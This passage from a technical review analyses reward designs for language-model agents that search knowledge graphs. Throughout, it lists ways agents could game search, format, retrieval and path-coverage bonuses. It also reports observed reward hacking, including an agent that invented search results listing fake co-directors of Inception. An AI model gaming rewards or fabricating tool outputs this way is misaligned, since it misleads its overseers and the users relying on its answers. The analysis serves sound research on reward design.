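More recent audits use questions that come with a reference path and compare the agent's path with it. *Theseus in the Graph* measures the difference by path edit distance, the number of links that must be added, removed or replaced to turn one path into the other. One of its graphs contains 24 people from two family trees. It is called Kinship but is unrelated to the Alyawarra graph of the same name. A typical question asks for the nephew of the son of Penelope's husband.

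Hernandez, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Path Matters*, gave the same test to small language models. At each step, the model saw the available links and chose one. The models had no training on the task, only one solved example in the prompt. The table combines results from both papers:

| System on the family graph | Hits@1 | Path edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk | – | 2.55 |
| Shortest path to the answer | – | 2.10 |
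| MINERVA | 94.1% | 2.17 |
| Lin and colleagues' agent | 91.8% | 2.42 |
| SQUIRE | 40.9% | 1.69 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 94.1% | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 91.1% | 0.16 |

Lin and colleagues' agent answered 92% of the questions correctly, but its paths were almost as far from the reference paths as random walks were. This version of the agent received only the terminal reward, so the embedding scores cannot have caused the mismatch. MINERVA was as accurate as Ministral 3, but its edit distance was ten times as large.

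Part of this gap comes from the task. The questions spell out the relations in order, and a language model can follow them word by word, whereas MINERVA receives the whole question as a single vector. Different family relations can also lead to the same person. Going to someone's father and then to his wife usually leads to their mother, but it counts as an error if the reference path goes to the mother directly. A large edit distance therefore shows that the agent did not follow the question's wording, but it is weaker evidence of bad reasoning than a human label.

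MINERVA's paths were much closer to the reference on a large Wikidata graph, with an edit distance of 0.83, and its Hits@1 was 88.0%. A random walk reaches the answer there about 0.6% of the time, compared with 9% on the family graph. With so few routes to the answer, the terminal reward may be enough to push MINERVA towards the intended one. But having few routes did not help Lin and colleagues' agent, whose edit distance was 2.95.

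Hernandez, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmark Graph Construction Shapes Multi-Hop KG Navigation*, tested the effect of the graph more directly. The question set PathQuestion-Large normally comes with a small graph of 6,505 entities, filtered to suit the questions. They kept the questions and answers but replaced this graph with the source graph of 416,249 entities, and trained MINERVA on each. Its accuracy (Hits@1) fell from 94.1% to 83.0%, while the overlap between its paths and the reference paths, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell more sharply, from 0.73 to 0.33. Counting the additional valid paths in the larger graph explained only a small part of the drop in overlap.

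The original benchmark also makes high accuracy easy to reach. On the filtered graph, a random walk ends at a correct answer 54% of the time. In a third of the released questions, the starting entity is a correct answer, so an agent can earn the full terminal reward by taking only self-loops.

Reference paths are also safer than shortest paths as a standard. *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs* (2025) found that questions with long intended paths often have a shortcut to the answer, and that the number of equally short routes grows exponentially with distance. Grading schemes such as the one in *GraphWalker* (2026) can therefore penalize a sound path because a shorter one exists. *GraphWalker* gives a path 10 out of 10 only if all its relations are semantically valid and it is the most efficient route to the answer.

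With language models, the answer can also be right when the path is wrong. In *The Path Matters*, Hernandez and colleagues let three models search the Wikidata graph more freely and then write a free-text answer. When Qwen3 kept one path at a time, 54.7% of its searches ended at a correct entity, but 70.0% of its written answers were correct. Rewarding correct written answers would therefore also reinforce some searches that ended at a wrong entity.

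## 2025 and 2026: rewarding language-model agents for search calls and format

Unlike MINERVA, a language model can answer a question without searching the graph. *KG-Hopper* (Wang and Yu, 2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answers 47% of questions in the WebQSP benchmark from memory and 73% with access to the graph but no extra training. Designers who want answers based on recorded facts therefore reward the agent for searching, and for writing its searches and answers in a format that a program can read. These process rewards are easy to calculate, but they can reward useless searches as much as useful ones.

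### One question from start to finish

KG-R1, the agent in *Efficient and Transferable Agentic Knowledge Graph RAG via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is a language model with 3 billion parameters that queries a server holding the graph. Each query retrieves either the relations that leave or enter an entity, or the entities at the other end of a given relation. The agent can make up to five queries per question.

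In one of the paper's examples, the model must name Victoria Beckham's children. In the first turn, it writes a sentence of reasoning and then a query for the outgoing relations from Victoria Beckham's node in the graph. A program extracts the query and sends it to the server. The server returns a list of relations that includes award nominations, celebrity break-ups and children, and the program adds it to the text the model reads before its next turn.

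In the second turn, the model selects the relation for children and queries it, and the server returns four names. The model then uses two more queries to check that one of the children, Brooklyn, has Victoria Beckham as a parent. Finally, it writes the four names between markers that identify them as its answer. If a query contains a misspelt name or a nonexistent relation, the server returns an error message, and the model can try again.

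### How GRPO turns rewards into learning

These agents learn by GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). For each question, the model makes N separate attempts, 16 in KG-R1, and each receives a reward R. An attempt's advantage is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_N)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_N)}$$

The algorithm makes the words of an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. For each token (a word or part of a word), it maximises:

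$$\min\big(\rho A,\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$$

Here ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model made the attempt. With ε = 0.2, raising a token's probability beyond 1.2 times its old value in one update does not increase the objective. The KL term keeps the model close to its starting version. Designers usually leave the text returned by the graph out of the calculation because the model did not generate it.

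An older algorithm, PPO, uses a similar limit but relies on a critic to predict the reward. GRPO uses the group's average instead.

When all the answers in a group are wrong, dividing by the standard deviation can make a small difference in bonuses move the model as strongly as the difference between a wrong answer and a right one. Suppose four attempts at a question all give wrong answers, but two of them receive 1.0 for format and searching while the other two receive 1.3. Their advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1. The advantages would be the same if the only reward were 1 for a correct answer and two of the four attempts were correct.

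This makes bonuses useful on hard questions, where the model would learn nothing from the answer reward alone. It also means that giving a flawed bonus a small weight is not enough to make it harmless.

### Four reward designs

KG-R1 has two kinds of reward. The agent earns a turn reward for each turn and a global reward for the whole attempt:

$$r_t=0.5\,v_{\text{format}}+0.5\,v_{\text{query}}+0.5\,v_{\text{answer format}}\qquad R=\mathrm{F1}+v_{\text{retrieval}}$$

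Each v is 1 if the agent passes a check and 0 otherwise. The query check requires a valid query with a non-empty result, and the answer-format check applies to the last turn. The retrieval check requires a correct answer to appear somewhere in the retrieved results. F1 compares the set P of answers the agent gives with the set A of correct answers:

$$\mathrm{F1}=\frac{2\,|P\cap A|}{|P|+|A|}$$

KG-R1 also changes GRPO so that each turn has its own advantage. The algorithm gives turn t the value r_t + λR, where λ is a scaling factor, and compares it with the values of all turns in all 16 attempts.

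Wang and Yu (2026), in *KG-Reasoner*, use a simpler sum for an agent that makes n searches:

$$R=\min(0.5\,n,\;0.8)+0.5\,[\text{correct format}]+1\,[\text{correct answer}]$$

KG-Hopper uses the same three terms and adds a score between 0 and 1 from a second language model that judges the reasoning.

Graph-RFT, described by Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Plan Then Retrieve*, can search the web as well as the graph. Its designers train it both on complete graphs and on graphs from which they have removed facts needed for the answer. Its accuracy reward, R_acc, is 0 if the format is wrong. Otherwise it is the F1 score or 0.1, whichever is higher. The overall reward is:

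$$R=\begin{cases}R_{\text{acc}} & \text{if } R_{\text{acc}}>0\\ 0.1 & \text{if } R_{\text{acc}}=0 \text{ and the graph or web results contain the answer}\\ -0.1 & \text{if the agent relied on the wrong source}\\ 0 & \text{if it earned none of the above}\end{cases}$$

An agent relies on the wrong source if it finds the answer on the web when the graph is complete, or fails to find it on the web when the graph is incomplete. Song and colleagues added this penalty because an agent might otherwise skip the graph and go straight to the web. To apply it, the designer must know whether the graph contains the facts needed for each training question. Song and colleagues know this because they removed the missing facts from the graph themselves.

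### The cheapest way to earn each bonus

The table compares the highest possible reward with the reward an agent can earn for a wrong answer with the least effort. The figures are calculated from the formulas, not taken from observed agent behavior. For KG-R1, λ is assumed to be 1.

| Agent | Cheapest behaviour | Reward with a wrong answer | Highest possible reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| KG-R1 | Repeat one valid query, then give any well-formed answer | 1 in each turn | 3 in each turn |
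| KG-Reasoner | Make any two searches, then give any well-formed answer | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| KG-Hopper | The same | 1.3 plus the judge's score | 2.3 plus the judge's score |
| Graph-RFT | Give any well-formed answer without searching | 0.1 | 1 |

In KG-R1, an agent could ask for Victoria Beckham's relations five times and earn a turn reward of 1 each time, with 0.5 for format and 0.5 for a valid query. However, the algorithm credits each turn only with its own turn reward and the global reward, so repeating the query does not increase the credit for earlier turns. A well-formed final answer also earns a turn reward of 1, so the agent gains no advantage by querying again instead of answering.

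The retrieval reward is easier to exploit. An agent that asks for long lists of entities is more likely to retrieve a correct one, and it then receives a reward of 1 even if its answer is wrong. It would receive the same reward for a perfect answer from memory.

KG-R1's answer reward is also unclear, because the answer is scored as right or wrong in the main text and by F1 only in the appendix. In one of the paper's examples, the agent names four films, including the only listed answer, so its F1 is 2 × 1 / (4 + 1) = 0.4. If a yes-or-no check accepted any list that included the right film, the agent would earn a reward of 1 and could raise its rewards by giving long lists.

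KG-Reasoner gives an agent 0.5 for its first search and 0.3 for its second, whatever the searches return. The format check seems to require a search, so an agent that answers correctly from memory would earn only 1.0, less than the 1.3 it would earn by making two pointless searches and answering wrongly.

The agent can earn still more by making two searches and answering correctly, so the bonus does not generally discourage correct answers. The problem is that it also rewards searches that make the answer worse, for example by adding misleading facts to the text. The 0.3 bonus for a second search makes up for a drop of up to 30 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer.

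Graph-RFT has the smallest loophole, since the easiest behaviour earns only a tenth of the full reward. But the printed formula makes its retrieval bonus nearly useless. Any well-formed answer already earns at least 0.1, so the agent can collect the bonus only when its format is wrong. The four cases also overlap. If a program checks them in order, it never penalises an agent for using the web when the graph is complete, because one of the first two cases always applies. If the penalty took priority instead, a correct answer found on the web would earn −0.1, less than a well-formed wrong answer. Song and colleagues compare training with and without the penalty, so their code presumably resolves the overlap in a way the formula doesn't show.

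### What the researchers observed

The only clear case of reward hacking in these four papers comes from KG-R1. When PPO replaced GRPO in training, the agent began inventing search results in the server's format. Asked who directed *Inception*, it made up a result listing Christopher Nolan, Barack Obama, Elon Musk, Albert Einstein and Michael Jordan. It then answered that Nolan had directed the film with the other four as co-directors.

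The paper attributes this to PPO's critic, which could not distinguish invented results from real ones. The bonus for valid queries probably did not cause it, because the appendix lists the turn rewards as switched off in the PPO run. The retrieval reward may have contributed. If the program looks for correct answers in the whole text, including results the agent invented, a longer list of names is more likely to earn the reward. The designer could prevent this by checking only what the server returned.

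The missing turn rewards also make PPO look worse than it is. On WebQSP, the full GRPO set-up reached 82.8% Hits@1, compared with 59.6% for PPO. But GRPO without turn rewards reached 69.3%, so the change of algorithm accounts for about 10 of the 23 points.

KG-R1 also searches often, averaging 4.4 queries per question in a speed test with 256 questions, close to its limit of five. A one-hop question takes only two queries, one for the relations and one for the entities. The extra queries may be useful checks, as in the Beckham example, or they may be unnecessary searches that the turn rewards encouraged. The paper gives no query count for an agent trained without those rewards.

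Rewarding retrieval did not stop KG-R1 from answering without evidence. On ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ), a benchmark with longer chains of reasoning, it answered 65.3% of the questions correctly, but its search results contained a correct answer for only 52.1%. It must have answered at least 13% of the questions correctly without retrieving the answer, presumably from memory.

Wang and Yu report no reward gaming in either of their papers. They found that KG-Hopper searched more often as training went on, and they take this as a sign of more complex reasoning. The search bonus could also have caused the increase, at least up to two searches per question.

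### Caps, penalties and gated bonuses

Wang and Yu cap the search bonus at two searches so that the agent does not keep searching just to collect rewards. Under GRPO, the bonus also cancels out once every attempt in a group makes at least two searches, because each attempt receives the same 0.8 and the algorithm subtracts the group average. The agent still has no reason to make its two searches relevant, or to skip the second when the first has found the answer.

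Another option is to penalise searches. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *HiPRAG*, warn that an agent may then stop searching even when it needs to. Their own agent searches Wikipedia articles instead of a graph, but its reward would also work for graph searches:

$$R=0.8\,A+0.2\,F+0.4\,A\,F\,\frac{N_{\text{good}}}{N}$$

A is 1 if the answer is correct, F is 1 if the format is correct, and N_good/N is the share of good steps. A step with a search is good if the model could not have answered the query from memory. A step without a search is good if its content is correct. Other language models judge both kinds of step.

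The last term is a gated bonus, which the agent receives only if both the answer and the format are correct. An agent with a wrong answer can earn at most 0.2, however well it searches. KG-Reasoner's lowest-effort strategy would therefore fail under this reward.

With the same model and training algorithm, adding the gated bonus raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks by 5 to 11 points, depending on the set-up. The details matter, as these results for one 3-billion-parameter model show:

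| Bonus | Accuracy | Unneeded searches | Faulty steps without a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 6.1% | 47.5% |
| Weight 0.2 | 59.6% | 5.5% | 44.5% |
| Weight 0.4 | 64.1% | 4.9% | 38.1% |
| Weight 0.6 | 62.5% | 5.2% | 39.0% |
| Weight 0.4, judging only searches | 58.8% | 4.9% | 52.7% |
| Weight 0.4, judging only steps without a search | 63.3% | 6.6% | 16.9% |

(The percentages of unneeded searches and faulty steps are shares of all searches and of all steps without a search.)

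When the bonus discouraged only unneeded searches, the agent searched too little, as Wu and colleagues had warned. Most of the accuracy gain came from discouraging unsupported claims.

Gating leaves three problems open. First, it makes the reward sparse again. If every attempt at a hard question fails, none receives the bonus, so good searches earn no more than bad ones. KG-Reasoner's ungated bonus still gives the agent something to learn from in this case.

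Second, the agent can trade accuracy for good steps, as it could with PoLo's gated pattern bonus. When the format is correct, a strategy with no good steps that is right with probability p earns 0.2 + 0.8p on average, while one with only good steps that is right with probability q earns 0.2 + 1.2q. The second strategy earns more whenever q is above two thirds of p.

Third, the agent can raise its share of good steps by adding trivial ones. If one of its two steps is good, it earns a bonus of 0.2. If it adds eight obvious but correct statements as separate steps, nine of its ten steps are good and the bonus rises to 0.36. Wu and colleagues do not report this behaviour, but they found that a large bonus encouraged short, cautious plans with too few corrections.

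### Do the bonuses improve accuracy?

The table shows how Hits@1 changed in the graph-search papers when the agents were retrained with one bonus removed at a time. The Graph-RFT results are for graphs with 40% of the critical facts removed.

| Agent | Reward removed | WebQSP | CWQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| KG-R1 | All turn rewards | 82.8 → 69.3 | 65.3 → 52.0 |
| KG-R1 | Retrieval reward | 82.8 → 78.7 | 65.3 → 62.6 |
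| KG-Reasoner | Search bonus | 93.2 → 90.7 | 78.1 → 75.4 |
| KG-Reasoner | Format reward | 93.2 → 91.4 | 78.1 → 76.8 |
| KG-Hopper | Search bonus | 83.2 → 82.4 | 61.1 → 60.8 |
| KG-Hopper | Format reward | 83.2 → 83.6 | 61.1 → 60.5 |
| Graph-RFT | Graph-retrieval reward | 86.3 → 82.7 | 67.2 → 65.8 |
| Graph-RFT | Web-retrieval reward | 86.3 → 83.5 | 67.2 → 66.3 |

KG-R1's turn rewards made by far the largest difference. Its designers removed the rewards for valid queries and correct format together, so the result does not show which of them helped.

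The other three agents probably depend less on bonuses because they had a warm start, in which their designers fine-tuned the language model on examples of well-formed searches before reinforcement learning. KG-R1 started reinforcement learning from an ordinary chat model. Wang and Yu give this explanation for KG-Hopper, which had already learned to use the search tool from 500 examples. The explanation also fits Graph-RFT, whose Hits@1 on CWQ fell from 67.2% to 46.4% without the warm start, a much larger drop than from removing either retrieval reward.

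A warm start cannot be the whole explanation, because KG-Reasoner had one too and used the same search bonus as KG-Hopper. Removing the bonus lowered KG-Reasoner's scores by an average of 2.5 points on four benchmarks and KG-Hopper's by 0.6 on the same four. KG-Hopper's judge may have partly replaced the bonus by rewarding sensible searches. The two agents also use different language models, and neither paper reports variation between training runs, so some of the small differences may be noise.

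The bonuses do not replace a reward for correct answers. When Wang and Yu removed KG-Hopper's answer reward but kept the search, format and judge rewards, its Hits@1 was 52.0% on CWQ and 75.7% on WebQSP, compared with 51.8% and 74.8% for the fine-tuned model before any reinforcement learning. Across all eight benchmarks, the agent without the answer reward averaged one point lower than the fine-tuned model.

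The most direct test would be to train the same graph agent once with all its bonuses and once with the answer reward alone. None of the four papers reports this comparison. When KG-R1 was trained without turn rewards, it still received its retrieval reward.

*KnowCoder-A1* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent mainly on whether its final answers are correct. The agent can look up types of entities, ask for small parts of the graph, and write and run queries in SPARQL, a language for searching graph databases. Because the reward is sparse, the designers start with a lenient standard for answers and make it stricter as training goes on.

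KnowCoder-A1 shows that an agent can learn to search a graph well without being rewarded for each search. Trained on about 6,700 samples, it reached an F1 of 80.5% on GrailQA, a benchmark that tests how well agents handle new kinds of questions. This was a relative improvement of 3.3% over KBQA-o1, the best earlier agent, and KnowCoder-A1 used a twelfth of the training data. On questions unlike those in training, the relative improvement was up to 11.1%.

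Chen and colleagues argue that supervising each step makes agents rigid. Earlier designers often broke a correct database query into steps and trained the model to copy those steps. Such examples contain no failed searches, so the model does not learn to recover from one. They also teach a single route when others may be better. For a question about a high school, a model trained this way kept looking for a relation that states an entity's type, although it could have identified the schools by name.

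This argument is about copying fixed steps, so it applies less to a bonus that an agent can earn with any valid search. KnowCoder-A1 also had a warm start that favoured searching. Stronger language models wrote its example searches, and Chen and colleagues kept only those in which the answer was correct and every part of it appeared in the search results, to stop the agent from relying on memory. The agent thus learned from these selected examples to base its answers on the graph, whereas KG-Reasoner's designers used a search bonus for this purpose.

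## 2025 and 2026: rewarding agreement with a reference path

A search bonus does not depend on whether the model uses what it finds. Several designs from 2025 and 2026 instead reward output that agrees with a reference path, a route through the graph that leads to the answer and that the designers treat as the correct reasoning. In *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, Kansal and Jha do this for a model that answers medical questions from memory, without searching a graph. They use the graph only to generate the questions and score the model's reasoning.

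### Medical questions built from paths

A program follows a path of one to five hops in a graph based on UMLS, the medical vocabulary behind the small test graph of the same name. A language model then turns the path into a question with four options.

In one five-hop question, a 17-year-old girl with Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer, has trouble eating during chemotherapy. Her doctor wants to improve her nutrition and muscle mass, and the model must choose the most important consideration. The correct answer is that she would need effective contraception, because some anabolic steroids can harm a fetus.

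Kansal and Jha fine-tuned Qwen3, an open language model, on 19,660 questions with example reasoning. They then trained it with GRPO on another 5,000 questions, for which it had to write out its reasoning (a trace) and choose one of the answer options. The training paths have up to three hops. The 3,675 test questions have two to five hops, to test whether the model can combine more facts than it had to in training.

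### The reward and its loophole

Let T(P) be the set of words in the names of the reference path's entities, and T(r) the set of words in the trace. Coverage is the share of the path's words that appear in the trace:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{|T(r)\cap T(P)|}{|T(P)|}$$

$$R=R_{\text{answer}}+\phi\,\min\big(1.2\cdot\text{coverage}+0.3\cdot\mathbb 1[\text{at least 2 matches}],\;1.5\big)$$

R_answer is 0.1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The factor φ reduces the path reward if the trace repeats itself. Kansal and Jha describe a minimum of two distinct matching entities, which should discourage trivial matches. In the formula, however, a trace with one match still earns credit for coverage and misses only the extra 0.3.

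The project page for *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* says the reward checks whether the trace mentions the right entities and relations, but the formula counts only entities. A trace that says the steroid oxandrolone is safe in pregnancy would therefore match as well as one that says it is unsafe.

For a path with three one-word entities and no repetition in the trace, the total rewards are:

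| Path entities in the trace | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | −1 |
| Two of three | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| All three | 1.6 | 0.5 |

A wrong answer that names every path entity earns more (−1 + 1.5 = 0.5) than a correct answer that names none (0.1). Kansal and Jha do not report any model exploiting this loophole in the formula.

A correct answer always earns 1.1 more than a wrong answer with the same trace, so the model gains nothing by answering wrongly on purpose. However, going from no coverage to full coverage adds 1.5, so the formula gives more weight to coverage than to correctness. A habit of listing many related medical terms could therefore increase the reward even if it made the answers somewhat worse.

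The model isn't shown the reference path, but it can often guess part of it because the question comes from that path. If the question names the first of three entities in the path and one of the options names the last, a trace that repeats only those two scores 1.1 out of a possible 1.5 without mentioning the entity that connects them.

### An ablation that the formula does not explain

Kansal and Jha compared rewards on a version of Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters. All but the first row below include the GRPO stage:

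| Reward | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (supervised training only) | 70.86% |
| Path only | 79.29% |
| Ordinary correctness only (1 or 0) | 79.46% |
| Penalised correctness only (0.1 or −1) | 79.54% |
| Path and ordinary correctness | 68.03% |
| Path and penalised correctness | 82.20% |
| All rewards | 55.21% |

The path reward alone worked about as well as a reward for correct answers. One likely reason is that the path contains information about the answer. In the Ewing's sarcoma question, the path includes pregnancy and oxandrolone, and a model that mentions both is likely to pick the option about contraception.

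Combining the path reward with ordinary correctness gave a worse result than either alone, while combining it with penalised correctness gave the best result. Kansal and Jha conclude that ordinary correctness can be unstable when combined with the path reward and that penalising wrong answers solves this.

This explanation is doubtful because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so only the gap between a correct and a wrong answer matters. That gap is 1.0 with ordinary correctness and 1.1 with the penalty. When correctness is the only reward, dividing by the standard deviation removes even this small difference. The two correctness-only runs therefore had equivalent rewards, and their accuracies differ by less than 0.1 points.

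Adding the path reward should barely affect this equivalence. Kansal and Jha sampled only two attempts per question, so after the division only which attempt earned more matters. Changing the gap from 1.0 to 1.1 reverses that order only if the wrong attempt's path reward exceeds the correct attempt's by between 1.0 and 1.1. This should be rare, yet the two runs differ by 14 points.

Something else probably caused most of the difference, such as unstable training or another change in the set-up. A copying error is also possible, because the paper also reports 68.03% for an unrelated run. If nearly identical rewards can produce results 14 points apart, the 2.7-point advantage of the best combination over correctness alone is weak evidence for the path reward.

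The other ablation in the paper also gives reason for caution. Here, Kansal and Jha skipped supervised training and applied GRPO directly to the original model, which scored 64.98%. Adding the path reward to ordinary correctness lowered accuracy at every size of training set:

| Training questions | Correctness only | Correctness and path |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 69.36% | 67.51% |
| 10,000 | 67.56% | 64.24% |
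| 24,660 | 70.18% | 68.41% |

None of these runs matched supervised training alone (70.86%). Kansal and Jha take this as evidence that the model must learn the individual facts before it can learn to combine them.

### Rewarding the appearance of reasoning

Kansal and Jha also tried a "thinking quality" reward, which depends only on the form of the trace. Half of the reward is for a trace longer than 20 characters, 30% is for words such as "first", "then", "therefore" and "finally", and 20% is for numbered lists. A penalty for repetition applies here too.

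A trace such as "1. First, read the options. 2. Then, therefore, finally, choose one" could score highly without any medical content. Kansal and Jha report that this reward was often unstable and led to reward hacking, in which the model produced "inefficacious chains" of reasoning.

Another reward measured how many words the trace shared with one written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model. The paper found that this reward encouraged the trained model to imitate Gemini's style but did not improve its reasoning.

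The run with all the rewards included both of these, and its accuracy was 55.21%, almost 10 points below the original model's. Kansal and Jha suggest conflicting rewards or reward hacking as the cause. They do not report a run that added only the thinking-quality reward after supervised training, so it is unknown how much that reward contributed to the drop. When they used all the rewards without supervised training, accuracy was 68.44%, so combining the rewards does not always cause such a drop.

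### The larger model and longer paths

The 14-billion-parameter model trained on the path reward and penalised correctness answered 83.62% of the test questions correctly, compared with 75.95% for a model with supervised training on all 24,660 questions. Its advantage was 7.5 points on four-hop questions and 11.1 points on five-hop questions, although neither model had trained on paths that long. Kansal and Jha attribute this to the path reward, which they call a "compositional bridge".

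This comparison does not separate the effect of the path reward from that of the rest of the GRPO stage, because no 14-billion-parameter model was trained with the correctness reward alone. On the smaller model, the correctness reward alone accounted for about three quarters of the improvement over supervised training.

The supervised stage adjusted only a small set of added weights, while the GRPO stage adjusted all of the model's weights. When Kansal and Jha restricted GRPO to the added weights on the smaller model, accuracy was only 66.75%.

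There is better evidence that the model did not simply memorise paths. Only 1% of the test questions share a chain of three triples with a training question, and the model did slightly worse on these (78.4%) than on questions that share no triples with the training set (82.0%).

The model was most accurate on five-hop questions, at 89.33%. This suggests that the number of hops is a poor measure of difficulty, since accuracy should fall with length if each hop is another step to get right. However, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which had not trained on questions from the same generator, did no better on longer paths than on shorter ones, and sometimes did worse.

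### Withholding the path reward from wrong answers

Later work from the same laboratory closes the loophole. Stephen and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience*, built a graph from a neuroscience textbook and gave their model a path reward only when its answer was correct:

$$R_{\text{path}}=\min\big((0.8\cdot\text{coverage}+0.3\cdot\mathbb 1[\text{at least 2 matches}])\,\rho,\;0.8\big)$$

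Here ρ is the repetition factor. The correctness reward is now 1 or −1, so a correct answer earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most −1, before any length penalty. In *Repair Before Reinforce*, Fonseka and Jha (2026) keep the earlier values of 0.1 and −1 but also withhold the path reward from wrong answers.

Stephen and Jha penalise traces above a certain length by up to 1 point. They say models commonly fail by writing longer and longer traces, which mention the path's words by chance. Coverage can reward this because adding words never lowers it. The repetition factor does not prevent it if the added words are all different.

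The cap of 0.8 introduces a new weakness. A trace with no repetition reaches the cap once its coverage is 62.5%. Stephen and Jha use two-hop paths in this stage, which have three entities, so naming any two is enough if each name is one word. A model can then earn the full path reward by repeating the first entity from the question and the last from the correct option, without naming the middle entity, which a two-hop question is meant to test.

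### Explore-on-Graph: matching whole triples

Kansal and Jha's questions come with a path because a program generated each question from one. Most question sets provide only the answer, so the designer has to find the path afterwards. *Explore-on-Graph* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses breadth-first search to find all paths from the question's entities to the answer, up to a maximum length. Gemini 2.5 Flash then discards the paths that do not fit the question's meaning. This filter is meant to remove the spurious paths that the 2021 benchmark found to be common, but its mistakes carry over into the reward.

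The model reads part of the graph as a list of triples in its prompt, writes a trace and gives its answers. Its reward is the F1 score of the answers plus a weighted path reward, which is the share of reference triples whose source, relation and target all appear in the trace. Requiring all three is stricter than matching entities alone, but they can appear in different sentences, so the trace does not have to state the fact.

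Yan and colleagues first train the model on the answer reward alone and add the path reward later. In a test on CWQ with three runs per setting, F1 was highest with a weight of 0.2 on the path reward and 0.8 on the answer reward. These weights avoid the loophole in Kansal and Jha's formula, because a wrong answer with a complete path earns 0.2, less than the 0.8 earned by a perfect answer with no path.

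The table shows the effect of removing the path reward:

| Benchmark | Measure | With path reward | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWQ | Hits@1 | 82.6 | 81.5 |
| CWQ | F1 | 73.9 | 70.8 |
| WebQSP | Hits@1 | 92.8 | 90.2 |
| WebQSP | F1 | 81.3 | 77.3 |

(The paper's main results give a Hits@1 of 86.6 on CWQ, but its repeated runs agree with the 82.6 shown here.)

The standard deviation between runs was at most about 0.4 points on these benchmarks, so the gains are probably real. F1 rose more than Hits@1, so the path reward helped most with finding complete sets of answers. The traces on CWQ were also about a quarter shorter, which suggests that the model was not padding them to match more triples.

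Yan and colleagues tried a looser path reward, which was less effective. It used graph edit distance to give partial credit to paths close to the reference. On CWQ, the best F1 with this reward was 69.7, lower than with no path reward.

### Reasoning by Exploration: rewarding paths outside the reference

In *Reasoning by Exploration*, Han, Guo and colleagues (2026) object to training a model on only the shortest path to each answer, because other routes may be just as valid. At each step through the graph, their model, RoE, reads the links leaving the entities it has reached, then lists any answers it has found and the paths to extend.

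The reference includes every route to a correct answer up to a maximum length. It also includes links that share a relation with a link on one of these routes, because the model often cannot predict which of these links leads to the answer. No filter removes routes that reach the answer by coincidence.

RoE receives five rewards at each step, which the designers add together:

- **Format:** a reward for output that a program can read.
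- **Answers:** the share of the step's reference answers that the model lists.
- **New answers:** 1 for each correct answer that is not among the step's reference answers, minus β for each wrong one.
- **Paths:** the share of the step's reference paths that the model lists.
- **New paths:** 1 for each path outside the reference that exists in the graph, minus β for each path with an invented triple.

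Yan and colleagues' path reward gives no credit for a triple outside the reference, but RoE's last reward does if the triple is in the graph. RoE can therefore earn credit for sound paths that the reference lacks, but also for irrelevant ones. Suppose RoE has to name Winston Churchill's nephews and sees 30 links from Churchill, of which only the two to his brother and his father are in the reference. Listing those two earns 1 for paths, while listing all 30 earns 1 + 28 = 29, because each of the other links, including those to his birthplace and his books, adds 1.

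The reward for new paths has no upper limit, while the reward for reference answers cannot exceed 1. A model could therefore increase its reward by copying every link it sees. This would also fill its later prompts with irrelevant paths, which might make other rewards harder to earn. Han and colleagues do not report this behaviour.

Removing the rewards for new answers and new paths noticeably lowered F1 on graphs the model had not trained on, and the model invented more answers. But this change also removed the penalties for wrong answers and invented triples. Losing those penalties could by itself explain the result, so the experiment does not show that rewarding new paths helps.

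The full system transfers well to other graphs. After training on WebQSP, RoE gave at least one correct answer to 93.9% of questions about a film graph, compared with 52.3% for the next best system. On CWQ, RoE found a correct answer more often than GNN-RAG, which uses a separate network to retrieve parts of the graph (66.5% against 63.6%). But RoE's F1 was lower (53.2 against 54.9), so it may list more wrong answers, which a reward for broad exploration could encourage.

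### Questions with several sound paths

Han and colleagues use Churchill's nephews to show that a question can have more than one good path. The short route goes from Churchill to his brother Jack and then to Jack's son John. The long route goes from Churchill to his father, then to Jack and then to John. Both support the same answer, but the path reward depends on which one the designer uses as the reference.

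In the table, each entity's name counts as one word and each trace names only the entities and relations on its own route:

| Reward | Reference | Short route in trace | Long route in trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kansal and Jha | Short route | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Kansal and Jha | Long route | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Yan and colleagues | Short route | 1 | 0.5 |
| Yan and colleagues | Both routes combined | 0.5 | 0.75 |

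Kansal and Jha's reward never scores the short route above the long one, because the long one includes all of the short one's entities. Yan and colleagues' reward halves the credit for the long route if the reference contains only the short one. If the reference combines both, a model has to describe both to earn full credit, although one is enough to justify the answer. The long route alone then earns more than the short one alone because it contains more triples.

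A designer could avoid this by comparing the trace with each sound path separately and using the best match. Both routes would then earn full credit. The designer would still need a list of all the sound paths, which becomes harder to compile as the number of hops grows.

Such a list needs checking because the long route can also lead to wrong answers. It goes from Churchill to his father, then to the father's children and their children, so it can pass back through Churchill and end at his own children, who are not his nephews. Han and colleagues' program avoids this particular mistake by not letting a path visit the same entity twice.

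Even a path used to write the question can be a poor guide to the answer. The reference path for the girl with Ewing's sarcoma passes through brain neoplasms (tumours) and hydroxycarbamide, another cancer drug. Nothing in the question suggests that she has a brain tumour or takes this drug.

The model's published answer is correct, and its trace mentions neither of the two irrelevant entities on the path. A five-hop path has six entities, so a trace without these two covers at most two thirds of it, counting whole entities. In training, such a trace would earn a path reward of at most 1.1, and the model would have to mention both irrelevant entities to earn 1.5.

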